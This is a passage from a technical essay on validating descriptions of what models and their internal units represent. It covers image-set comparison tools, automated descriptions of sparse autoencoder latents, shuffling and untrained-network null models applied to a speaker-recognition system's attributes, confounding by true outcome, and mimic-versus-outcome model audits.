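| VisDiff | 1.8% | 29.0% |
| With a medical captioning model | 9.7% | 78.1% |
| With a medical ranker as well | 29.0% | 78.1% |
| Full RadDiff | 47.4% | 90.4% |

Replacing CLIP with a medical ranker tripled how often a correct description came first, without changing how often the list contained one. CLIP had therefore ranked many correct descriptions too low, because it could not detect the finding in an X-ray. The full system also gives the language model the images, feeds the best candidates into later rounds and zooms in on relevant regions. The final improvement, from 45.6% to 47.4%, is one pair, since each pair counts for 1.75 percentage points.

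The same could happen with voices. If a phonetician proposes "breathy" and scores the recordings with a ranker that cannot detect breathiness, she will reject a description that may be correct. She should first check the ranker on recordings labelled by people. A simple measurement sometimes makes the ranker unnecessary. VisDiff's candidates suggested that the newer Stable Diffusion produced more frames and borders, so Dunlap and colleagues searched the images for long, straight white lines and found them in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older one's.

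### Describing the data or the model

A good description of two groups may have nothing to do with a model. If investigators group X-rays by the doctors' diagnosis, replacing the model doesn't change the groups, so the description can only be about the data. If they group the X-rays by the model's output, another model could produce different groups, so the description may describe the model.

| Comparison | What formed the groups | Subject of the description |
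|---|---|---|
| VisDiff: two versions of the photo collection ImageNet | source of the photographs | data |
| VisDiff: memorable and forgettable pictures | people's memory | data |
| VisDiff: photographs that two classifiers got wrong or right | model output and true label | candidate for the models |
| VisDiff: two versions of Stable Diffusion | which model made the image | candidate for the models |
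| RadDiff: pneumonia patients who died or survived | true outcome | data |
| RadDiff: X-rays that a network confidently called White or Asian | model output | candidate for the model |
| LatentDiff: dogs with surfboards or motorcycles | human annotations | data |
| Driving study: pedestrians in Singapore and Boston | location | data |

Groups based on errors need particular care, because an error depends on both the model's output and the label. For photographs that two ResNet classifiers got wrong, VisDiff's top descriptions included "people interacting with objects". Dunlap and colleagues checked this with a separate program that detects people. One classifier was correct on 67.2% of photographs with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other on 68.8% and 72.3%. People may make an object harder to recognise, but photographs with people may also contain several objects, which would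 make the single "correct" label partly arbitrary.

Shen and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' race from X-rays, then used RadDiff to compare the images it most confidently classified as White with those it most confidently classified as Asian. RadDiff described more medical devices and abnormalities in the White group and more normal lungs in the Asian group. Shen and colleagues conclude that the network uses confounders from how the images were made instead of anatomy, and that it underdiagnoses Asian patients. The comparison doesn't establish either claim. The network makes no diagnoses, so the comparison can't show that it underdiagnoses anyone. If the network's confident predictions are mostly correct, grouping patients by recorded race would give almost the same groups, and RadDiff would describe the same differences even if the network used none of them. Among patients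 recorded as Asian, comparing those the network classifies as White with those it classifies as Asian would be more informative.

In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) built CompCon, which gives two image generators identical prompts to remove differences in the input data. CompCon proposes a visual difference, describes the prompts that produce it, writes new prompts to fit that description and runs both generators again. For example, PixArt added flames in response to prompts about strong emotions, while the other generator did not. Testing on new prompts can show that a description is wrong, so a candidate description that passes has better support than one drawn from a fixed collection.

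In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) worked from a model's weights instead of its outputs. They trained classifiers for breast masses and skin lesions on the numbers that CLIP computes for each image. CLIP represents words in the same way, so they could approximate each classifier's weights by a weighted sum of the numbers for 14 general adjectives. "Asymmetric" and "large" pointed to malignant breast masses, and "round" and "symmetric" to benign ones, which agrees with medical knowledge.

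However, the cosine similarity between these sums and the real weights was only 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions. The adjectives account for about 1% of the squared length of each set of weights. CLIP's usual versions have 512 or 768 dimensions, so 14 random directions would account for about 2–3%. The sums could still give outputs similar to those of the real weights, because images vary more in some directions than in others. Comparing the outputs on held-out images would test this directly.

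### How a language model describes a latent

Language models also contain attributes that nobody has named. As a language model processes text, it represents each *token*, a word or piece of a word, by a long list of numbers. One number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that converts the list into a longer one, whose entries are called latents, and a decoder that reconstructs the original numbers from the latents. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one concept.

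Like BA-LR's attributes, the latents have no names and each is absent from most inputs, but there can be millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to write the descriptions.

1. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active.
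2. For each latent, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it, and marked the active tokens and the strength of the activity.
3. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, for a short description of what the passages had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million latents.

This step uses only the positive group. A describer who sees forty passages about calculus may write "mathematics", but cannot tell from them that the latent ignores algebra. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were often precise but did not fit weaker ones. Drawing examples evenly from every level of strength could make the description too broad to be useful.

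A latent may also have no simple description in terms of its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words related to reputation. It was active where such words were likely to come next, but the preceding text followed no simple pattern.

### Testing the description on other texts

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages that activate a latent from passages that don't. In *detection*, a second language model receives the description and several new passages, and decides which ones activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

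Fuzzing and detection scores can expose different mistakes in a description. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the", but only in legal documents, and its description is "the word 'the'". Fuzzing can give this description a high score, because it identifies the right token. Detection gives it a lower score, because other passages contain "the" without activating the latent. The description "legal documents" scores higher on detection than on fuzzing, because it identifies the right passages but not the token.

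Both scores depend on the passages chosen for comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages per latent for detection: ten chosen at random, two that activate the latent most strongly, and two sampled with a preference for strong activation. If none of the random passages activates the latent, always answering "inactive" is correct 71% of the time. A few random passages can also hide that a description is too broad, as BA-LR's balanced groups can. If a latent responds only to the word "integral", the description "mathematics" may still classify all 14 passages correctly, because few random web pages discuss mathematics. Passages about algebra that lack the word "integral" would reveal the mistake. Investigators can also compare the scores with those for latents from an untrained network.

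A low score could mean that the description is poor or that the latent has no clear pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) presents a test that needs no description. An evaluator receives several passages that activate a latent and one that activates only other latents, and must find the odd one out. If the evaluator succeeds but the description scores badly, the passages have a recognisable pattern that the description probably misses.

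Researchers have found some mistakes in the descriptions by using the latents for a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) identified the latents that best predicted properties of text and then examined their automatic descriptions. Some descriptions fitted the task and others were wrong. Some of the most predictive latents seemed unrelated to the meaning of the task, as if they responded to an accidental regularity in the data.

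Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, warn that language models both write and score these descriptions, so an error they share can go unnoticed. Their system collects descriptions from three language models and three scores for each description, then points people to the cases most worth inspecting. People decide whether the description missed a feature of spelling or context, the latent has no coherent pattern, or two latents divide one concept arbitrarily. A classifier learns from these judgements and labels the rest. Three experts used the system on 16,384 latents. Agreement among the language models helps people choose what to inspect, but the models may have learned the same habits from similar training text, so people still need to check some descriptions on which all three agree.

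### Asking people to name a difference in faces

People can propose the descriptions themselves. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would order jail before trial. The pixels alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Age, gender, race, skin colour and four impressions known from psychology, such as trustworthiness, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest could include facial features that nobody had named, as well as accidents of lighting or training.

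Two real faces differ in too many ways for people to find the relevant difference easily. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a second network to alter each mug shot so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell while the face otherwise changed as little as possible. This produces something close to a minimal pair without anyone first having to guess the property. An investigator with access to the network's internals and a good voice generator could try the same with BA9.

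Participants saw these pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. They then described the difference in their own words, and over 30% of them named something like "well-groomed", according to Bocconi University. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not interpret the pairs themselves, because they might have seen what they expected to see.

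A separate group of people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan made new pairs that did not differ in grooming. This time participants named the difference "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or rounder face. The two new features explained far more of the network's predictions than the known features other than gender did.

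These ratings support a description of the network. Ludwig and Mullainathan also compared the ratings with judges' actual decisions, which supports a separate claim about the data. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. The difference in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have proved that grooming causes the decisions.

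### Whether listeners can hear a component

In *LISE*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can hear what a speaker network represents. LISE rewrites the network's output for each speaker as 35 components, each with a weight of zero or more. For each component, 25 listeners heard the three speakers with the highest weights and the three with the lowest, then sorted the speakers ranked fourth to sixth from either end into the two groups.

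Listeners were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 59.1% with components from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, and 49.0% with 35 of the 512 yes/no attributes from another method, probably Ben-Amor's later version of BA-LR.

The last figure is weak evidence that BA-LR's attributes are inaudible. Each attribute has only two possible values, so thousands of the 5,994 speakers must tie. Unless Wu and colleagues ranked speakers by how often they showed the attribute, the top six were an arbitrary choice among everyone who had it. For LISE, the top six were the most extreme speakers. The LISE result is also limited, because listeners judged only the top and bottom 0.1% of speakers, not average voices. Each component's accuracy depends on at most six new speakers, however many listeners judged them.

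Listeners may also have succeeded by noticing something other than what the component represents. Some volunteered descriptions, and those for the five best components included "slower-paced female", "young female, rapid tempo" and "male, creaky voice". If a component's top speakers are all women and its bottom speakers all men, a listener can score 100% by listening for sex alone, so the test doesn't show whether the component represents tempo or creak. Wu and colleagues found that three of the 35 components varied with the language spoken.

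For BA-LR, an investigator could combine this listening test with Ludwig and Mullainathan's use of separate raters. One group of listeners would name the difference between recordings with and without BA9, matched on sex, language and, if possible, microphone. A second group would receive only that name and use it to sort recordings of new speakers, including ordinary voices. If the second group sorted no better than chance, the name would be wrong or too vague to use, even if everyone in the first group had agreed on it.

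## Testing against chance and against untrained models

If listeners can sort new recordings using only the name "breathy", the name works better than guessing, but that is a low standard. Investigators can compare a description with several *null models*, which are versions of the test without the thing they want to claim.

| Null model | What the investigator removes | What a better result on the real data supports |
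|---|---|---|
| Attribute values shuffled between speakers | any link between the attribute and the voice | attribute and descriptors go together in this collection |
| Values shuffled only among speakers of the same sex | any link except through sex | sex alone does not explain the association |
| An untrained network of the same design | everything the network learned | the description fits something that came from training |

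Tests on new speakers and new collections belong after the shuffling tests and before the untrained-network test, because they show whether an association holds beyond the recordings used to find it.

### Shuffling whole speakers

A shuffling test shows how well a procedure would do if the attribute were unrelated to the voice. In BA-LR's two groups, all the extracts from one speaker have the same attribute value, so an investigator can shuffle the values between speakers while keeping each speaker's extracts together.

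1. Divide the speakers into a training set and a test set. Select descriptors and train the tree on the training speakers, then record its accuracy on the test speakers.
2. Within each set, sort the speakers into bands by their number of extracts, so that shuffling hardly changes the size of the groups.
3. Within each band, deal out the labels "present" and "absent" again at random. All of a speaker's extracts get the speaker's new label and keep their own acoustic measures.
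4. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels, including the selection of descriptors, and record the accuracy.
5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 a total of 999 times.
6. Count the shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If four shuffles do as well as the real labels, the p-value is 0.005. Repeating the selection of descriptors in step 4 is essential, because selecting them once with the real labels and shuffling only afterwards underestimates how well chance can do.

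Shuffling single extracts would treat them as independent and make the test far too easy to pass. With 100 speakers, 100 extracts each and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, about 72% of unrelated descriptors would appear significant at the 1% level. Shuffling whole speakers reduces this to the intended 1%.

The score in steps 1 and 4 has to come from the test speakers, because a large tree can memorise shuffled labels. In the 2025 study by Millot and colleagues, the tree needed only eight levels of questions to classify the gender of all 433 training extracts correctly. A somewhat deeper tree could probably do the same with genders shuffled between speakers.

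The same study shows why it matters to shuffle labels by whole speaker when the test set is small. Millot and colleagues also trained a tree to predict gender, age group and phonation type together, which gave 17 possible answers. It was right for 13% of the test extracts, which they compare with about 6% for random guessing. The difference is about six extracts, so lucky guesses on one speaker's extracts could account for most of it. Shuffling the labels between speakers would show how often that happens.

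BA-LR has 205 attributes, so some will have high accuracy by luck. An investigator can allow for this by repeatedly moving each speaker's entire list of attributes to another speaker, training all 205 trees, and recording only the highest accuracy each time. If an attribute's real accuracy exceeds 99% of these maxima, it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

Passing this test shows only that the descriptor and the attribute are associated. In the earlier example of headset hiss, the rule "present if the pitch is above 160 hertz" agrees with the attribute on 160 of 200 recordings. If each recording comes from a different person, shuffled attribute values would agree with the rule on about 100 recordings and rarely on more than 115. So the rule passes easily, even though pitch has no effect on the network.

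Shuffling the attribute within each sex gives a p-value of 1 instead. Each shuffle keeps the number of women and the number of men with the attribute the same. Since every woman's pitch is above 160 hertz and every man's is below it, the rule agrees with the attribute on exactly 160 recordings every time. Pitch therefore adds nothing to what the speaker's sex already predicts. The investigator could run the same test for microphone type, but only if somebody had noted it for each recording.

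### New speakers and new collections

Testing on new speakers guards against memorised voices but not against patterns specific to the source of the recordings, such as which speakers use a headset. Ben-Amor and colleagues tested their trees on VoxCeleb1, which, like VoxCeleb2, is drawn from YouTube videos of celebrities.

They also measured how well BA-LR recognises speakers on two more demanding collections, SITW with 180 speakers and VOiCES with 100, but they report the accuracy of the trees only for the two VoxCeleb collections. Testing the trees on VOiCES would be especially useful because, as they point out, its speech content and recording conditions differ significantly from those of the training data.

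The best collection for testing a description is one in which the suspected confounder does not vary. The Dutch recordings from the forensic study of BA-LR contain only men. A tree that was accurate only because it separated women from men would classify nearly all of these speakers the same way, and its accuracy on balanced groups would fall to about 50%. According to Ben-Amor, the recordings were also made with several kinds of equipment in both quiet and noisy places, so one could also use them to test whether a description still holds when recording conditions change.

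Accuracy may fall because the descriptors fitted only the original collection, or because the descriptors are still right but their cut-offs are wrong. A telephone line, for instance, removes the highest and lowest frequencies, which shifts many measures of the spectrum. To distinguish the two causes, the investigator can keep the descriptors, retrain the tree on some speakers from the new collection and test it on others. If the accuracy recovers, only the cut-offs were wrong. She should test each attribute separately, because the average drop of 0.11 on VoxCeleb1 could include some descriptions that lost no accuracy and others that failed.

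### Why a random network is easy to describe

A description can pass all these tests and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. BA-LR's network receives the energy in a set of frequency bands, and Ben-Amor's diagram shows that it later summarises how much its internal signals vary over the recording. Before training, its weights are random, so it mixes the band energies in arbitrary proportions, but the result is still a function of the sound. The 88 acoustic descriptors summarise the same sound, so many of them will vary with that result.

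A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose a random attribute is present whenever some mixture of sound properties is above its average, and everything follows a normal distribution. If the available descriptors account for a share s of the variation in the mixture, the best rule based on them is right with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

With s at 10%, the accuracy is already 60%, the same as the training accuracy of BA-LR's weakest tree. With s at 80%, it is 85%. These descriptions would also hold for new speakers and in new collections, because the random network processes every recording the same way.

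If a random attribute is mostly present in loud recordings, "loud" is a correct description of it. But the description is not evidence that the network learned to use loudness to recognise speakers.

### An untrained version of BA-LR

Ben-Amor and colleagues report no shuffled or untrained baseline for their trees, and Millot and colleagues compared their 2025 results only with random guessing. In their 2024 study, Millot and colleagues compared eight selected attributes with the average activity of all 206 attributes in their version. The average had no significant link to sex, pitch or the h1−h2 measure of phonation. That result doesn't show that the eight are unusual, because attributes more active in women and attributes more active in men cancel out in an average. Running the same models on eight randomly chosen attributes would have been better, although those attributes would also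 come from a trained network.

An untrained baseline would require little new work. The investigator would give a network of the same design random weights, calculate its attributes for the same recordings and train one tree for each attribute. She would repeat this with several sets of random weights, since one set could be unusual.

- *Frequency.* The outputs of an untrained network may be active in nearly every recording or in almost none. She should set a cut-off for each output so that the random attributes are about as common as the real ones, because BA-LR's trees are more accurate for rarer attributes.
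- *The negative group.* BA-LR's rule accepts only speakers who never show the attribute. If a random attribute appears in 20% of extracts regardless of the speaker, 99% of speakers with 20 extracts will show it at least once, and the negative group will be almost empty. For this comparison she should group the extracts of both networks simply by whether the attribute is present.

If the trees for the trained network are clearly more accurate on new speakers, training has made the attributes easier to describe in acoustic terms. If the accuracies are similar, the descriptions may still be right, but their accuracy is not evidence that training produced what they describe. The trained attributes could be harder to describe than the random ones if the network has learned properties of the voice that the 88 measures do not cover.

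Researchers in other fields have used this kind of check for years. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not be explaining what the classifier had learned.

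In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes such as Devbunova's. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The probe could succeed only by memorising words, so they subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. For BA-LR, an investigator could toss a coin for each speaker, train a tree to predict the result from the attributes, and test it on other extracts by the same speakers. The tree would probably do well because the attributes identify speakers, which is one more reason to test on new speakers.

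### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-network test to descriptions written by a language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at several depths. They then did the same for three random versions and one control.

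| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Step 0 | used Pythia's own weights from before training |
| Re-randomised, all weights | replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, except word vectors | did the same, but kept the trained numbers that represent words at the model's input and output |
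| Noise control | kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

Unlike Pythia's starting weights, the re-randomised versions have the same overall scale as the trained weights. In the noise control, the word "paper" has a different representation each time, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random. Llama 3.1 70B described them and then took the fuzzing test on marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The detection test on whole passages gave similar results. Heap and colleagues also trained the autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much text, and the pattern did not change.

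The published examples show what the latents of random models respond to. In one re-randomised model, the three strongest passages for a latent mention the Starkville symphony orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The latent was responding to the token "Stark", but Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another latent responded to "tasks", and its description mentions tasks, responsibilities and jobs in a professional context. This second description would pass many tests because passages containing "tasks" fit it, but it is worded as if the latent represented a general idea. Latents of the trained model can get such descriptions too. Llama described one in terms of economic concepts and growth, but it was active on the word "Development" in all three of its strongest passages.

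### A measure that told the models apart

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to contain more abstract latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They added up its activity on each token in its strongest passages, converted the totals to shares and calculated the *entropy* of the shares:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is one token's share. If a latent is active only on "papers", the entropy is 0. If its activity is divided equally among eight tokens, the entropy is 3.

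In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers combine words into more general ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the noise control, it was high throughout because the latents did not respond to any particular token.

High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. Heap and colleagues found the clearest difference between the trained and random versions of the largest model when they plotted each latent's entropy against its description score. In the random versions, latents that responded to many tokens usually had poor descriptions. The trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens but had accurate descriptions. Only these latents suggest that the model has learned to group different words by meaning.

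The measure can also miss learned latents. A latent that is active on "the" only in legal documents has an entropy of 0, although it depends on the context as well as the word. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure, not a direct test of abstractness.

For voices, the equivalent would be to look for attributes shared by recordings that sound different. A random network could easily produce an attribute for loud recordings, but it is less likely to produce one that is present whenever a speaker has a certain regional accent, whatever the pitch, microphone or sentence. An accurate description in terms of accent would therefore be better evidence of learning than an accurate description in terms of loudness.

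### What the random models prove

Heap and colleagues offer an explanation that partly defends the autoencoders. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features out of many. In symbols, x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature is and most of its entries are zero. A random layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, which gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged. Each feature now points in a different direction, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Text already has this sparse structure, because any given word is absent from most sentences, so an autoencoder that finds the word "papers" in a random model has found a real feature.

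They also found signs that random networks can add such structure. When they passed pure noise through a small random network, an autoencoder needed fewer active latents to represent the output than to represent the noise itself. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more in the Pythia models.

The random models' description scores were relatively low for the smallest Pythia model, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of a single-layer language model had found a clear difference between trained and random weights. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the data. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the relation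 between several pieces, so a random network does not get it directly from the input, as it does a word.

In BA-LR, pitch and loudness are more like words than like knight forks, because they are present in the input and an untrained network can pass them on. The untrained baseline therefore matters most for descriptions based on pitch and loudness, which are also the descriptions the 88 acoustic measures are most likely to produce.

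### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked a different question. They kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random, to see whether the autoencoder itself had to learn anything. An autoencoder's decoder holds one direction for each latent, which it uses to rebuild the model's activity. They trained three restricted versions:

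- *Frozen Decoder*: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: each direction may move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random start.
- *Frozen Encoder*: random weights fix what each latent responds to, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They describe the results as a near tie. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On *probing*, which measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. They were 0.73 and 0.72 on *editing*, in which researchers change latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

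These figures come from different restricted versions. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder at a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
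| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder came closest to full training on probing but did badly on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest on editing but did badly on probing. Across all models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons may also involve real differences that were too small to detect.

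The editing score also has a high baseline. An edit with no effect should score about 0.5, because the score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. In Llama-3-8B, one restricted autoencoder failed completely, with a reconstruction of 0 and a probing score of 0.5, which is chance. Its editing score was still 0.485, and the fully trained version scored only 0.527. Both scores are close to 0.5, so neither version edits well.

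For descriptions, the Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline, because a description covers what activates a latent, and this version fixes that at random. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent and then classify 100 passages, half of which activated it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88, but its encoder was trained. That score shows that good descriptions do not require learned directions in the decoder, but it does not show that latents with random activation patterns are as easy to describe as learned ones.

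Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger case with artificial data, which they built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on these data. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct its input fairly well with the wrong units.

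An investigator could adapt this test to BA-LR by randomizing only the weights of the trained network's last layer, which produces the attributes. Each new attribute would be an arbitrary mixture of voice properties the network had learned. If trees described these mixtures as accurately as they describe BA9, the network's training might still matter, but BA9 would not be special as a unit.

### Scores that pass the checks

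Later work has applied the same checks to the scores themselves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity. Scores based on matching latents to annotated concepts were clearly lower in both null conditions, and one, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero. Other scores hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Investigators should therefore test a score on a null model before using it to judge descriptions.

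Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether latents that are active on a text stay active on a paraphrase of it. In their smallest autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, rare latents stayed active 65% of the time and common ones almost always. In a larger autoencoder that allowed more latents to be active at once, rare latents stayed active 58.5% of the time. A low rate counts against a description worded in terms of meaning, but it does not always mean a fault, because a latent that represents a single word should switch off when the paraphrase removes that word.

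Another check is whether separately trained autoencoders learn the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, the share of latents with a close match in the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Description scores alone would not have revealed this difference, because they did not rise consistently with more data.

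For BA-LR, the corresponding experiment is to retrain the network from different random weights and look for an attribute present in the same recordings as BA9. If one appears in most training runs, BA9 probably reflects something stable in the voices or in how people recorded them. If none does, the description of BA9 may still be accurate for the existing network, but a phonetician would have little reason to treat BA9 as a natural way to group speakers.

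## Comparing the model's output with the true outcome

BA9 has no true outcome to compare with its output, but many black boxes do. BA-LR as a whole has one, because two recordings come from either the same speaker or different speakers. When investigators know the true outcome, they can check whether a descriptor separates the model's outputs only because it separates the outcomes.

### Cows, camels and grass

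Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. Grass appears in 900 of the cow photographs and 100 of the camel photographs. The grass model labels a photograph "cow" if it contains grass and "camel" otherwise. The shape model uses only the animal's outline and mislabels a random 10% of each class. Both models are therefore right 90% of the time.

| Photographs | Share with grass, grass model | Share with grass, shape model |
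|---|---|---|
| All called "cow" | 100% | 82% |
| All called "camel" | 0% | 18% |
| Cows called "cow" | 100% | 90% |
| Cows called "camel" | 0% | 90% |

An investigator who forms the groups by output alone will include grass in the descriptions of both models. This is a mistake for the shape model, whose answers correlate with grass only because cows stand on it.

Comparing only the cows corrects the mistake. The shape model labels 900 of them "cow" and 100 "camel", and 90% of each group has grass (810 and 90). The grass model labels a cow "camel" only when the grass is missing.

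Holding the outcome fixed is a form of matching on the true class. For BA-LR, an investigator could take only pairs of recordings by the same speaker and compare those with high likelihood ratios to those with low ones. If the high pairs usually share a microphone and the low pairs don't, the microphone may be affecting the likelihood ratios.

### Errors that follow the descriptor

The check correctly shows that the shape model doesn't rely on grass, but only because the model's errors are random. Suppose instead that the cows without grass are mostly in dark barns, where their outlines are hard to make out. The shape model recognises 95% of the cows on grass and 45% of the others, so it still classifies 900 of the 1,000 cows correctly. Now 95% of the cows it calls "cow" have grass, compared with 45% of those it calls "camel". Grass therefore separates the model's outputs within the cow class,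 even though the darkness causes the difference.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose the shape model is perfect, but a random tenth of the photographs in each class have the wrong label. The photographs labelled "cow" then include 900 of cows and 100 of camels, and the model classifies all of them correctly. Grass appears in 90% of the photographs it classifies as "cow" and 10% of those it classifies as "camel". The model therefore appears to rely heavily on grass because some of the labels are wrong.

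If the labels are correct, a perfect model never calls a cow "camel", so the investigator has no group of errors to compare with the correct outputs. A nearly perfect model makes only a handful of errors, which may be unusual in several ways at once.

### Fitting the same model twice

Investigators can fit the same kind of readable model twice instead of splitting the data by outcome. They train a surrogate, called the *mimic model*, to reproduce the black box's output, and an *outcome model* to predict the true outcome. Both models use the same descriptors and cases, so investigators can compare them descriptor by descriptor.

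In the grass example, grass is the only descriptor, so each fitted model consists of two probabilities. These are convenient to compare by their *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| What the readable model is fitted to | "Cow" with grass | "Cow" without grass | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Shape model | 82% | 18% | 3.0 |
| Grass model | 100% | 0% | infinite |
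| Cautious grass model | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |

The cautious grass model also uses only grass, but it outputs a 90% probability of "cow" if there is grass and 10% if there isn't. Its gap is the same as that of the true class, so the comparison finds no difference, although the model depends entirely on grass. Comparing two fitted models shows whether the output varies with a descriptor more or less than the outcome does, but not whether the black box uses the descriptor. Comparing only the cows would reveal that the cautious grass model uses grass, because its output changes with grass among cows too.

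Psychologists have compared people's judgments with the truth in this way for decades, in what they call the *lens model*. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* gives the usual form, in which one weighted sum of cues predicts the true state of affairs and another, using the same cues, predicts a person's judgment. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study in which physicians examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how long each would survive. The researchers compared these judgments with the actual survival times. The standard lens model equation divides the correlation between judgment and truth, r, into four components:

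r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the sum fitted to it, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the sum fitted to them. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, which is high when the judge makes good use of information that is not among the cues.

### Distill-and-Compare

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used paired models to audit risk scores. They assumed that an auditor cannot run the black box on new cases, because companies rarely allow this. The auditor has only a table of people's scores, later outcomes and some of their characteristics. The table may lack some of the score's inputs, and the people in it may differ from those whose data the company used to develop the score.

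Two decision trees with different questions are hard to compare, so Tan and colleagues chose *additive models*, in which each descriptor has its own curve:

prediction = constant + h₁(age) + h₂(number of earlier offences) + …

The curves can take any shape, and the model can include extra terms for pairs of descriptors. To compare the two models, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's age curve from the mimic's. Where the difference is positive, the risk implied by the score is higher at that age than the risk estimated from outcomes.

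The subtraction works only if both models use the same scale. With a police score from Chicago, for example, the actual risk was almost the same for all scores up to about 350 points and then rose steeply, so a 50-point difference meant much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Tan and colleagues therefore *calibrated* such scores by fitting a rising curve from the score to the log-odds of the outcome, and trained the mimic on the converted values. For scores that already had a straight-line relation to the log-odds, they trained the mimic on the raw points. This still leaves the two models in different units, so anyone repeating the method should rescale those scores too.

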